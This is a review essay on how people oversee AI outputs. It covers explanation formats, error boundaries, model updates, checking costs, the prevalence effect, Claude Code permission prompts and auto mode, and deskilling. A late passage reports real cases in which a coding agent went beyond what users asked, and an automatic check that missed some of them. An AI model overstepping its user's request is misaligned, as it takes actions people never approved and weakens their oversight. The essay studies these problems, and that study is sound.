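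People may find an explanation more persuasive just because it is longer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people treat length and fluency as signs of expertise, and may also mistake having read a fluent explanation for having understood the problem.

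### Explanations that did help

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the visual puzzles with LSAT questions. Each of 80 students answered ten questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted a right answer and how often they replaced a wrong one with the correct choice. The second measure is stricter than the detection rate because it excludes cases where participants rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one.

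| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Greater trust alone cannot explain both effects. These participants were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The set contained only four wrong answers, so the result may depend heavily on those particular explanations.

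In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students worked on the visual puzzles. Those who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The effort of checking may explain the contrast. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes, as with the written directions through the maze. The experiments also used different models, so this remains a guess.

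Gor and colleagues found similar evidence in the trivia tournaments, where players abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the AI's explanation contained specific clues from the question. In one round, an AI teammate confirmed the players' answer with 95% confidence and another gave a different answer with 80%. The players correctly trusted the less confident one because its explanation drew on the text of the question. This was not a randomized comparison, so explanations with specific clues may have come from better AIs or gone with easier questions.

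Players were also drawn to features that did little to predict whether an answer was correct. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both as rated by a language model. Players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how closely its wording resembled the question's (66%). Only the use of evidence from the question was among the six strongest predictors of both correctness and players' choices. These were experienced players who wanted to win, so surface features can sway careful readers too.

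### A trial with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of explanation formats in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw the plain diagnosis.

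The detection and false alarm rates below come from how often radiologists in the trial followed GPT-4's diagnosis, or the top entry in the case of the list. Ranges run between the results for cases with sound explanations and those for cases with flawed ones.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 69–75% | 10–19% |
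| Ranked list of five | 13 of 20 | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 70% | 6–9% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis rejected about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped more by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists who saw it also got slightly better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer errors when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format.

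The ranked list was the most harmful format. Radiologists followed its top entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where that entry was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. Length doesn't explain the difference between formats, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. Some of the difference may come from the cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on different ones in each format.

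In a smaller experiment, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians made diagnoses with explanations shown as decision trees, highlighted text, tables or flowcharts. The formats differed in mental effort and time taken but not significantly in diagnostic accuracy, though so small a sample could easily miss a difference. Physicians trusted and preferred highlighted text, which resembles how they already read clinical notes. Spitzer's radiologists rated the formats in their study about equally helpful, although the ranked list made them much worse at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Asking overseers which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them catch errors.

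### How overseers adapt to explanations

An overseer who reviews hundreds of replies will probably look for shortcuts. In the lease example, the employee might at first open every cited clause and find that it matches. After a few weeks, the employee may accept a reply just because it cites a clause number. The explanation can still be checked, but the employee now responds to its format instead of its content, as with the fluent paragraph. If the AI then gives the right clause number with the wrong notice period, the employee will miss the error.

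There is little direct evidence that this happens. Most of the experiments show that people respond to length, quotations and format, but not whether they learned to do so from the AI. Readers may have formed these habits by reading other people's explanations, just as they bring their own understanding of "very likely". Participants in the news study saw only three explanations, and the radiology trial measured performance at only one point in time.

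The clearest hint of learning comes from the book review task in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Explaining the AI's preferred answer improved people's accuracy on the reviews it got wrong by 5% compared with showing its confidence alone, the opposite of the effect on the other tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones people rarely made without its help. Bansal and colleagues think participants saw these obvious mistakes, got feedback, and learned to rely on the AI less despite its explanations. Participants on this task were also the most likely to say they had ignored the AI. Bansal and colleagues offered the learning interpretation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

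Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze studies to keep people from adapting to the AI during the main task. In pilot studies, people's behavior was unstable until they got used to the AI, so the researchers added practice mazes with feedback. They then withheld feedback during the main task to keep people's opinion of the AI from changing. Their results therefore describe people after brief practice, and don't show whether people would still trace the path after a thousand mazes.

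Gor and colleagues did follow people over several rounds, and teams got much better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, as the previous section described. The teams may have learned to read the explanations more critically or just learned which AI to trust, but the study did not track the two separately.

People may learn from experience to stop trusting explanations just because they are fluent, but that probably depends on the feedback they get, as it does with confidence scores. The property company may find out about a wrong date only if a tenant complains, and by then the employee may have forgotten the explanation.

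### When an explanation improves detection

The experiments suggest that an explanation may need to meet several conditions to help people catch an AI's errors. Checking it has to be much less work than doing the task or searching for the error unaided. This depends on the overseer as well as the format, since a logical argument is easy to check only for someone who can follow it. The overseer also needs a reason to make even that small effort, as the 50-cent bonus in the maze studies shows.

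A wrong answer also has to leave a visible flaw in the explanation. The mazes guaranteed this, but real systems do not. Suppose clause 14 of the lease did require 45 days' notice, but an addendum on the last page raised it to 60. The AI's explanation would match the clause, and an overseer who checked only the clause would approve the wrong date with more confidence than before. Fok and Weld's example of a useful quotation comes from questions about simple facts, which a single passage from a trusted source can settle, but few leases or medical records are that simple.

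Finally, the explanation has to cover the kind of error that matters. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Similarly, the highlighted patch in the radiologist's tool lets the radiologist reject a false flag quickly, but when the tool misses a bleed, there is no patch to check, and the radiologist can catch the error only by reading the whole scan.

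## What unwritten rules do people develop for working with an AI?

After a few months of working with an AI, most overseers have noticed where it tends to go wrong and developed rules of thumb. An employee who checks an AI's replies to tenants may decide that the dates are fine unless the lease has an addendum. Many of the radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed had learned to attribute the AI's flags beside the falx to calcium deposits. These rules determine which outputs overseers examine closely and which they approve after a glance.

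Overseers also repair an AI's mistakes, often without telling anyone. An employee who spots a wrong date in a drafted reply will probably correct it and send the reply, since reporting the mistake would take longer. A programmer whose coding assistant cannot see what a program does when it runs may add lines that log each step, then paste the log into the next request. The programmer may also write a test that fails whenever the assistant brings back an old bug. A colleague who finds that test a year later will not know that it makes up for a weakness in the assistant.

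*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes long-term fieldwork with specialists who check the codes on patients' medical records. The specialists treated the AI's suggested codes as a "rough draft" and corrected them until they could take full responsibility for the result. The final codes alone therefore don't show which parts came from the AI and which from the specialists' corrections.

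### Learning where an AI fails

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019, not the 2026 paper with the same main title on language models as overseers), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people form unwritten rules for working with an AI. They define an AI's *error boundary* as a function that labels each case by whether the AI gets it right. The overseer uses a personal approximation of this function to decide when to trust the AI. Where the approximation differs from the real boundary, the overseer accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one.

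In the researchers' game, players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and an AI named Marvin suggested an answer for each one. A player who accepted the suggestion earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The right answers were random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects, but players could learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, accepting everything earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, the same as always pressing "compute", so players could expect to make money only if they learned where Marvin failed.

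For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. The player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player worked out that color didn't matter, and made far fewer mistakes after about round 45. The early rule was *over-fitted*, or too narrow, so the player accepted wrong answers. A player who distrusted Marvin on everything small would have an *over-generalized* rule and would also reject right answers.

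Players earned more when Marvin's failures followed one simple pattern, such as red squares, than when there were two, such as red squares and small circles. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to search.

Irregular failures were harder still. If Marvin failed on most of the objects that fit a pattern and on no others, players' choices improved over time. But in a version where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%. Learning the pattern was also worth less in that version, since accepting an object outside it earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4. Each failure outside the pattern cost 16 cents and looked like evidence against the rule, even though it was the best one.

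These results probably overstate how well the players learned, because the researchers dropped the bottom quarter of performers to remove careless ones, which would also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few other studies have compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with the AI.

### How a better AI can make the team worse

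Once an overseer has learned an AI's error boundary, an update that makes the AI more accurate can still do harm by changing where it fails. Suppose the property company's AI drafts 100 replies about notice dates. It ignores lease addenda, so it gets the date wrong for the 20 tenants whose leases have one and right for the other 80. The employee has learned to work out those 20 dates from the leases and accept the rest, so every tenant gets the right date.

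The vendor then releases a version that is right 85% of the time. The table shows two possible updates. One moves the failures to 15 month-to-month tenants, none of whom has an addendum. The other still fails on leases with addenda, but only on 15 of the 20. The employee follows the same rule in both cases. Earnings are based on the payments from the game, and the employee earns nothing for a date worked out alone.

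| | Before the update | Update moves the failures | Update narrows the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong dates the employee accepts | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tenants who get the right date | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 24% (20 of 85) | 6% (5 of 85) |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $0.20 | $3.20 |

If the failures move to different cases, the AI's accuracy rises by five points but the team's falls by 15. The experienced employee now does worse than a newcomer with no rules, who would accept everything and earn $1.00. If the AI instead fails on fewer of the same cases, the employee loses nothing and may eventually notice that some dates on leases with addenda are now right.

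Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Players worked through 150 objects, and updates after the first half raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Scores improved for players whose update introduced no new kinds of error. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. Other players got an equally accurate update that failed on objects Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than players whose Marvin never changed. Their scores settled again once they had learned the new pattern. Unlike the employee, though, players got feedback after every object.

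The same researchers measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a *compatibility score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the lease example, the score is 65/80, or 81%, if the failures move, and 100% if they narrow.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining changes which cases a model gets wrong. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained models all ranked people by risk better, but their compatibility scores, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, were only 40% to 76%. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths. If the old version of that model was right more than 62.5% of the time, the new one must have been less accurate overall, despite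 ranking patients better. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is larger than a typical update, so these scores may exaggerate the problem.

Developers can reduce it by changing what they train for. Training normally minimizes a loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the model is on each example. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

$$L_c = L + \lambda \cdot D$$

Here *D* equals the ordinary loss on examples that the old version got right and zero on the others, and *λ* sets the weight of *D*. With *λ* = 1, a mistake on an example that the old version got right counts double. In their tests, a moderate *λ* made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, while pushing for very high compatibility reduced performance more.

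### Three radiology departments

Real overseers have to find the error boundary without being told after each decision whether they were right. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports how 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital did this. The fieldwork began in 2019, lasted ten months and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each of three departments, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at an AI tool's result. The tools gave no reasons and disagreed with the radiologists in most cases.

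Chest radiologists looking for lung cancer investigated their disagreements with the AI tool. They zoomed in on each area the tool marked, changed the contrast, scrolled through the surrounding tissue and compared older scans. The tool marked three areas that one radiologist had not flagged, and he dismissed one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The radiologists felt more certain after this work, even when they overruled the tool.

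Breast radiologists mostly disregarded the tool. They saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One said that the tool would "pick up everything", including harmless scars, and most dismissed its extra marks after a brief look. Another said she could not call off a biopsy of an area she found suspicious just because the tool had not marked it. Under these two rules, the tool had almost no chance of changing a diagnosis.

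The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an x-ray of the hand with standard images, one for each year of age. Its tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. Radiologists had no way to relate that precision to their own method, so when the tool disagreed with them, they compared the same x-ray and images again and usually kept their first answer. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered, because the tool had agreed with pediatric radiologists in over 95% of published test cases on whether a child's bone age was normal, the question the diagnosis has to settle.

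Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the chest radiologists did more because the tool reduced their uncertainty, they had more time, and a CT scan offers many more views than an x-ray. Based on the game, another reason may be that the breast radiologists couldn't predict their tool's errors. One complained that it had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her. She saw no pattern in its errors, as with the version of Marvin that failed irregularly, and it is reasonable for someone with three minutes per patient to ignore such a tool.

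The study cannot show which department's habits were best for patients, because the hospital lacked long-term outcomes to compare with the diagnoses. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back over an area the tool had left unmarked, and a colleague judged it benign after more images. If the first radiologist had relied on the tool, the patient might have avoided the extra tests. But we would need many such cases, including any cancers the tool missed, to know whether the radiologists' rule was too cautious.

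The tools in this study are now old, but the uncertainty about how to use them seems to have lasted. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a summary of a 2025 editorial, quotes the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar saying that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol recommend giving AI and radiologists separate tasks. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that most studies still test the algorithm alone and not with the radiologists who use it, which makes it harder to settle how the tools should be used.

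### Filling in what a risk score leaves out

Overseers sometimes know things that an AI's data does not contain, and their rules can then be better than any its developer could write. For example, staff on the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports a family. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A call screener uses the score and the caller's account to recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation must go through an override process.

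Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 of these workers over about 37 hours. The workers had a good idea of what could push a score too high. The score tends to rise with the number of earlier reports, so they discounted it when separated parents seemed to be reporting each other. They overrode one high score that seemed to reflect the father's record, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also corrected scores that were too low. They investigated one low-scoring family because of what the caller had said about a visiting relative, since the tool had no data on the relative's presence.

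Some evidence suggests that this judgment works. Kawakami and colleagues cite a statistical analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that hotline workers reliably detected and overrode the tool's erroneous recommendations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced. That comparison does not show whether using the tool increased or reduced disparities.

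Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, explain more generally why people can add something here. A machine contributes data, such as records and sensor readings, while a person contributes context that nobody has recorded. In their example, an algorithm predicts from health data how much care an emergency patient will need, but the staff know that a patient who doesn't speak the local language will need more. In the assembly-line game, Marvin sees every feature of an object and the player sees only some, so players can learn when Marvin fails but never have relevant information that Marvin lacks.

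The hotline workers had to develop their rules largely by themselves. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county publishes documentation about the tool but tells workers little about the model, because its administrators feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but found that workers developed their own theories about how the tool worked. Workers discussed puzzling scores with each other, and call screeners made a game of guessing a score before the tool displayed it.

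The guessing game can teach a worker to predict that the tool will give a family a score of 19, but not whether 19 is the right score for that family. Players of the assembly-line game found out whether Marvin was right, but hotline workers saw only the score and had to judge from their own knowledge of the case whether it made sense.

### What goes wrong with rules that nobody writes down

Any of these rules can be wrong, and overseers rarely test them. Repeated reports about a family may come from feuding parents or from several people who have each seen something alarming. If workers dismiss the reports as a feud, the county may never investigate, and the workers will have no reason to doubt their rule. It is even harder to tell whether the workers or the tool was right because workers look mainly for an immediate threat to the child, whereas the score concerns the next two years. A score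 of 19 for a family with no urgent problem could be a sound prediction, even if the workers regard it as an error.

Unwritten rules can also disappear when staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Because staff turnover in this work is high, the researchers recommend that agencies find ways to preserve institutional knowledge. The findings don't prove that the senior workers were right to depart from the scores. Senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation even when the score and other case details were similar, so they may have been more cautious.

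A rule that was accurate when someone learned it may also be out of date. In 2018, Allegheny County added the type of allegation to its tool's inputs because workers had asked for it. Before then, workers were right to think that the score ignored what the caller alleged, and to adjust for that. A worker who kept adjusting by the same amount afterward would count part of the allegation twice. The breast radiologists formed their low opinion of their tool over years of use, during which the vendor updated it many times, so some of what they had learned may have been about versions the hospital no longer used.

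Developers could warn overseers about each update, but Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical. Updates can come too often for repeated training, and they can change a model's behavior in ways nobody can summarize in understandable terms. Developers could instead design updates around what users already rely on. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a particular user if the new version is still right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. To check this, a developer has to know when the user trusts the model. Some users leave a partial record, such as the permission settings in which programmers list the commands a coding agent may run without asking. The employee's rule about addenda exists only in the employee's memory, so the vendor cannot test a new version against it.

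Without that information, a developer can aim for an update that is compatible with every possible user, meaning it gets right every case the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues consider this difficult in practice and suggest minimizing new errors. But a low total may not protect a particular overseer. In the lease example, an update with only three new errors could still lead the employee to approve three wrong dates if all three errors fell on leases without an addendum.

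## How does checking change when an AI keeps being right?

Suppose the property company's AI never gets an update and rarely gets a date wrong. The employee who opened every lease in January may open very few by June, having worked out that checking takes more time than it saves. Or the employee may still open each lease but read it less attentively. Months of approving dates without working any out may also have made the employee worse at spotting a wrong one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between over-trust, fatigue from repeated approval requests, and lost skill in people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own).

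These explanations need different remedies. A bonus for catching errors may help if the employee is saving effort, but it won't restore a lost skill.

### When a check is worth making

As the comparison of slow and quick lease checks showed, checking less can be sensible. In general, a check pays if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a wrong date takes 500 minutes to correct once it has reached a tenant, and a five-minute check finds 80% of wrong dates.

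| AI's error rate | Average saving per check | Cost of a check | Cheaper policy | Wrong dates sent per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes | 5 minutes | Check every reply | 4 |
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Check none | 10 |

Checking takes as much time as it saves when the AI's error rate is 1.25%. When the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the employee has good reason to stop checking, and more wrong dates then reach tenants than before. The company still saves time overall, because the total time lost to checking and errors falls from 7 minutes per reply to 5.

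This reasoning is sound only if the employee knows the quantities in it, and these are hard to learn from everyday experience. If the true error rate were 1.25%, the employee would need about 300 checks, or 25 hours of work, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong date. Most people would feel sure of the AI long before then.

The employee also needs to know the error rate for each kind of reply. Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 are wrong, and 8 of the 10 go to the 100 tenants whose leases have an addendum. Checking a reply then saves an average of 32 minutes if the lease has an addendum and less than a minute if it doesn't. An employee who knew only the overall error rate of 1% would check neither kind of reply.

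Whether an employee checks also depends on who bears the loss. If the tenant loses most of the 500 minutes and the employee loses only 50, checking saves the employee time only when more than 12.5% of dates are wrong. That is ten times the threshold at which checking saves time overall. Deadlines and output targets raise the employee's threshold further by making it harder to spare time for each check.

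The formula also leaves out some effects of checking. An overseer who checks will sometimes reject a right answer, which makes checking less worthwhile. But checking lets the overseer learn the error rate and stay in practice, so a check can be worth making even when it is unlikely to find an error. When somebody notices an error, the overseer may raise their estimate of *p* and check more closely for a while.

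Some loss of scrutiny is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarizes experiments in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Noticing an obvious error takes almost no effort, so they had probably stopped looking or were looking without taking much in. The essay gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was.

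### Why people miss what is rare

People who keep checking an AI's work can still get worse at catching its errors. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reviews findings that people with a heavy workload have less attention left for monitoring imperfect automation and take much longer to detect its errors. Many older attention experiments used brief signals, so anyone whose mind wandered missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people doing medical screening can look for as long as they like, as can someone reading a lease. But even with unlimited time, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

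In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more across a wide range of tasks. They attribute the effect mainly to a change in response bias, with little change in how well people can tell targets from other things. A leading account is that people who expect few targets require stronger evidence before calling something a target and stop searching sooner.

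When an AI is rarely wrong, it is often reasonable to demand stronger evidence before objecting to its output. Suppose an AI writes replies to tenants, and something looks odd about 80% of the wrong replies and 10% of the right ones. If half of all replies are wrong, an odd-looking reply is wrong 89% of the time. If 1% are wrong, it is wrong only 7% of the time, so an employee who objected to every odd-looking reply would nearly always be mistaken. The employee learns to let odd-looking replies pass, including the few that are wrong.

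Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 images in a single session of about three hours.

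The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half the images showed cancer. All six readers in the session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The frequency of cancer was not the only difference, since the readers in the session also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

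Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Immediate feedback helped people learn to read confidence scores, as an earlier section described, but when errors are rare it mostly teaches them that objecting is a mistake. Overseers who seldom hear how their decisions turned out may therefore suffer less from the effect than laboratory participants do. The mammogram study gives reason to doubt this, because radiologists in the clinic get no immediate feedback and still missed more cancers.

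Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses. It failed in one experiment where 10% of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them, because a majority vote among such people misses even more. A company that adds a second reviewer would do better to let either one stop an output.

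### Rare cancers and a computer aid

An AI aid can make the prevalence effect worse for the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a cancer, and the tool flags 90 of these along with a tenth of the healthy scans. Cancer is then present in about one in 900 of the unflagged scans, compared with one in 100 of all scans, so a radiologist has less reason to expect it when reading one. A better tool would make cancer rarer still among the unflagged scans.

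*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments on how people search for rare cancers with a computer aid. The 152 participants, who were not radiologists, each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. The aid was right on 67% of the images and failed to flag 10 of the 30 cancers. People generally missed more of the cancers that the aid failed to flag than of those it flagged. The gap was widest when the aid labeled every image, so that each unflagged cancer came with a message that cancer was absent or unlikely. People missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. In one version, however, people missed more cancers on flagged images than on unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

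No group worked without the aid, so the experiments don't show whether people would have done better alone. Although the cancer was rare, the aid was wrong on a third of all images. To test how a reliable AI affects scrutiny, researchers would need to vary only how often the AI is wrong.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

The coding agent Claude Code comes closer to that situation, because nearly all of its commands are probably safe. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence about how carefully users check, since a perfectly careful programmer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

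The difference fits the cost rule. A plan is one decision that shapes a lot of later work. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, each with a tiny chance of harm. Programmers may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier research which found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Someone who believes this has good reason to read the plan and approve the commands without checking them, which works only while the agent follows its plan.

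Many programmers have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every shell command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python, which can run practically anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A broad rule allows both a harmless test script and one that deletes a database, even though the loss *L* is very different.

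In Anthropic's trial, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could reasoning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to expect another. The two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

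Anthropic used the trial to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans. The check blocked 89% of the same planted commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check let through.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, so it had an interest in this result. It also says that users who adopt auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. The trial's design probably helped the check too, because testers with no project of their own at stake had little reason, under the cost rule, to look closely. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Neither effect seems likely to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

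The comparison also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. The check missed 17% of them, usually because it identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

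### Loss of skill

The probability *d* that a check finds an error depends on the overseer's ability as well as on attention and effort. The best-known evidence that using AI can reduce it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. (It has nothing to do with the detection rate for AI errors used elsewhere here.)

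*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centers used an AI that marks suspected growths on some dates but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

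Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors they studied performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

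| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before AI to after it in either Norwegian group. The two studies may have measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their less experienced doctors were also still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a decline. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a dispute between rival teams doesn't explain the difference.

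A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), had a similar result to the Norwegian one. Over three years at one center with AI in half of its examination rooms, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

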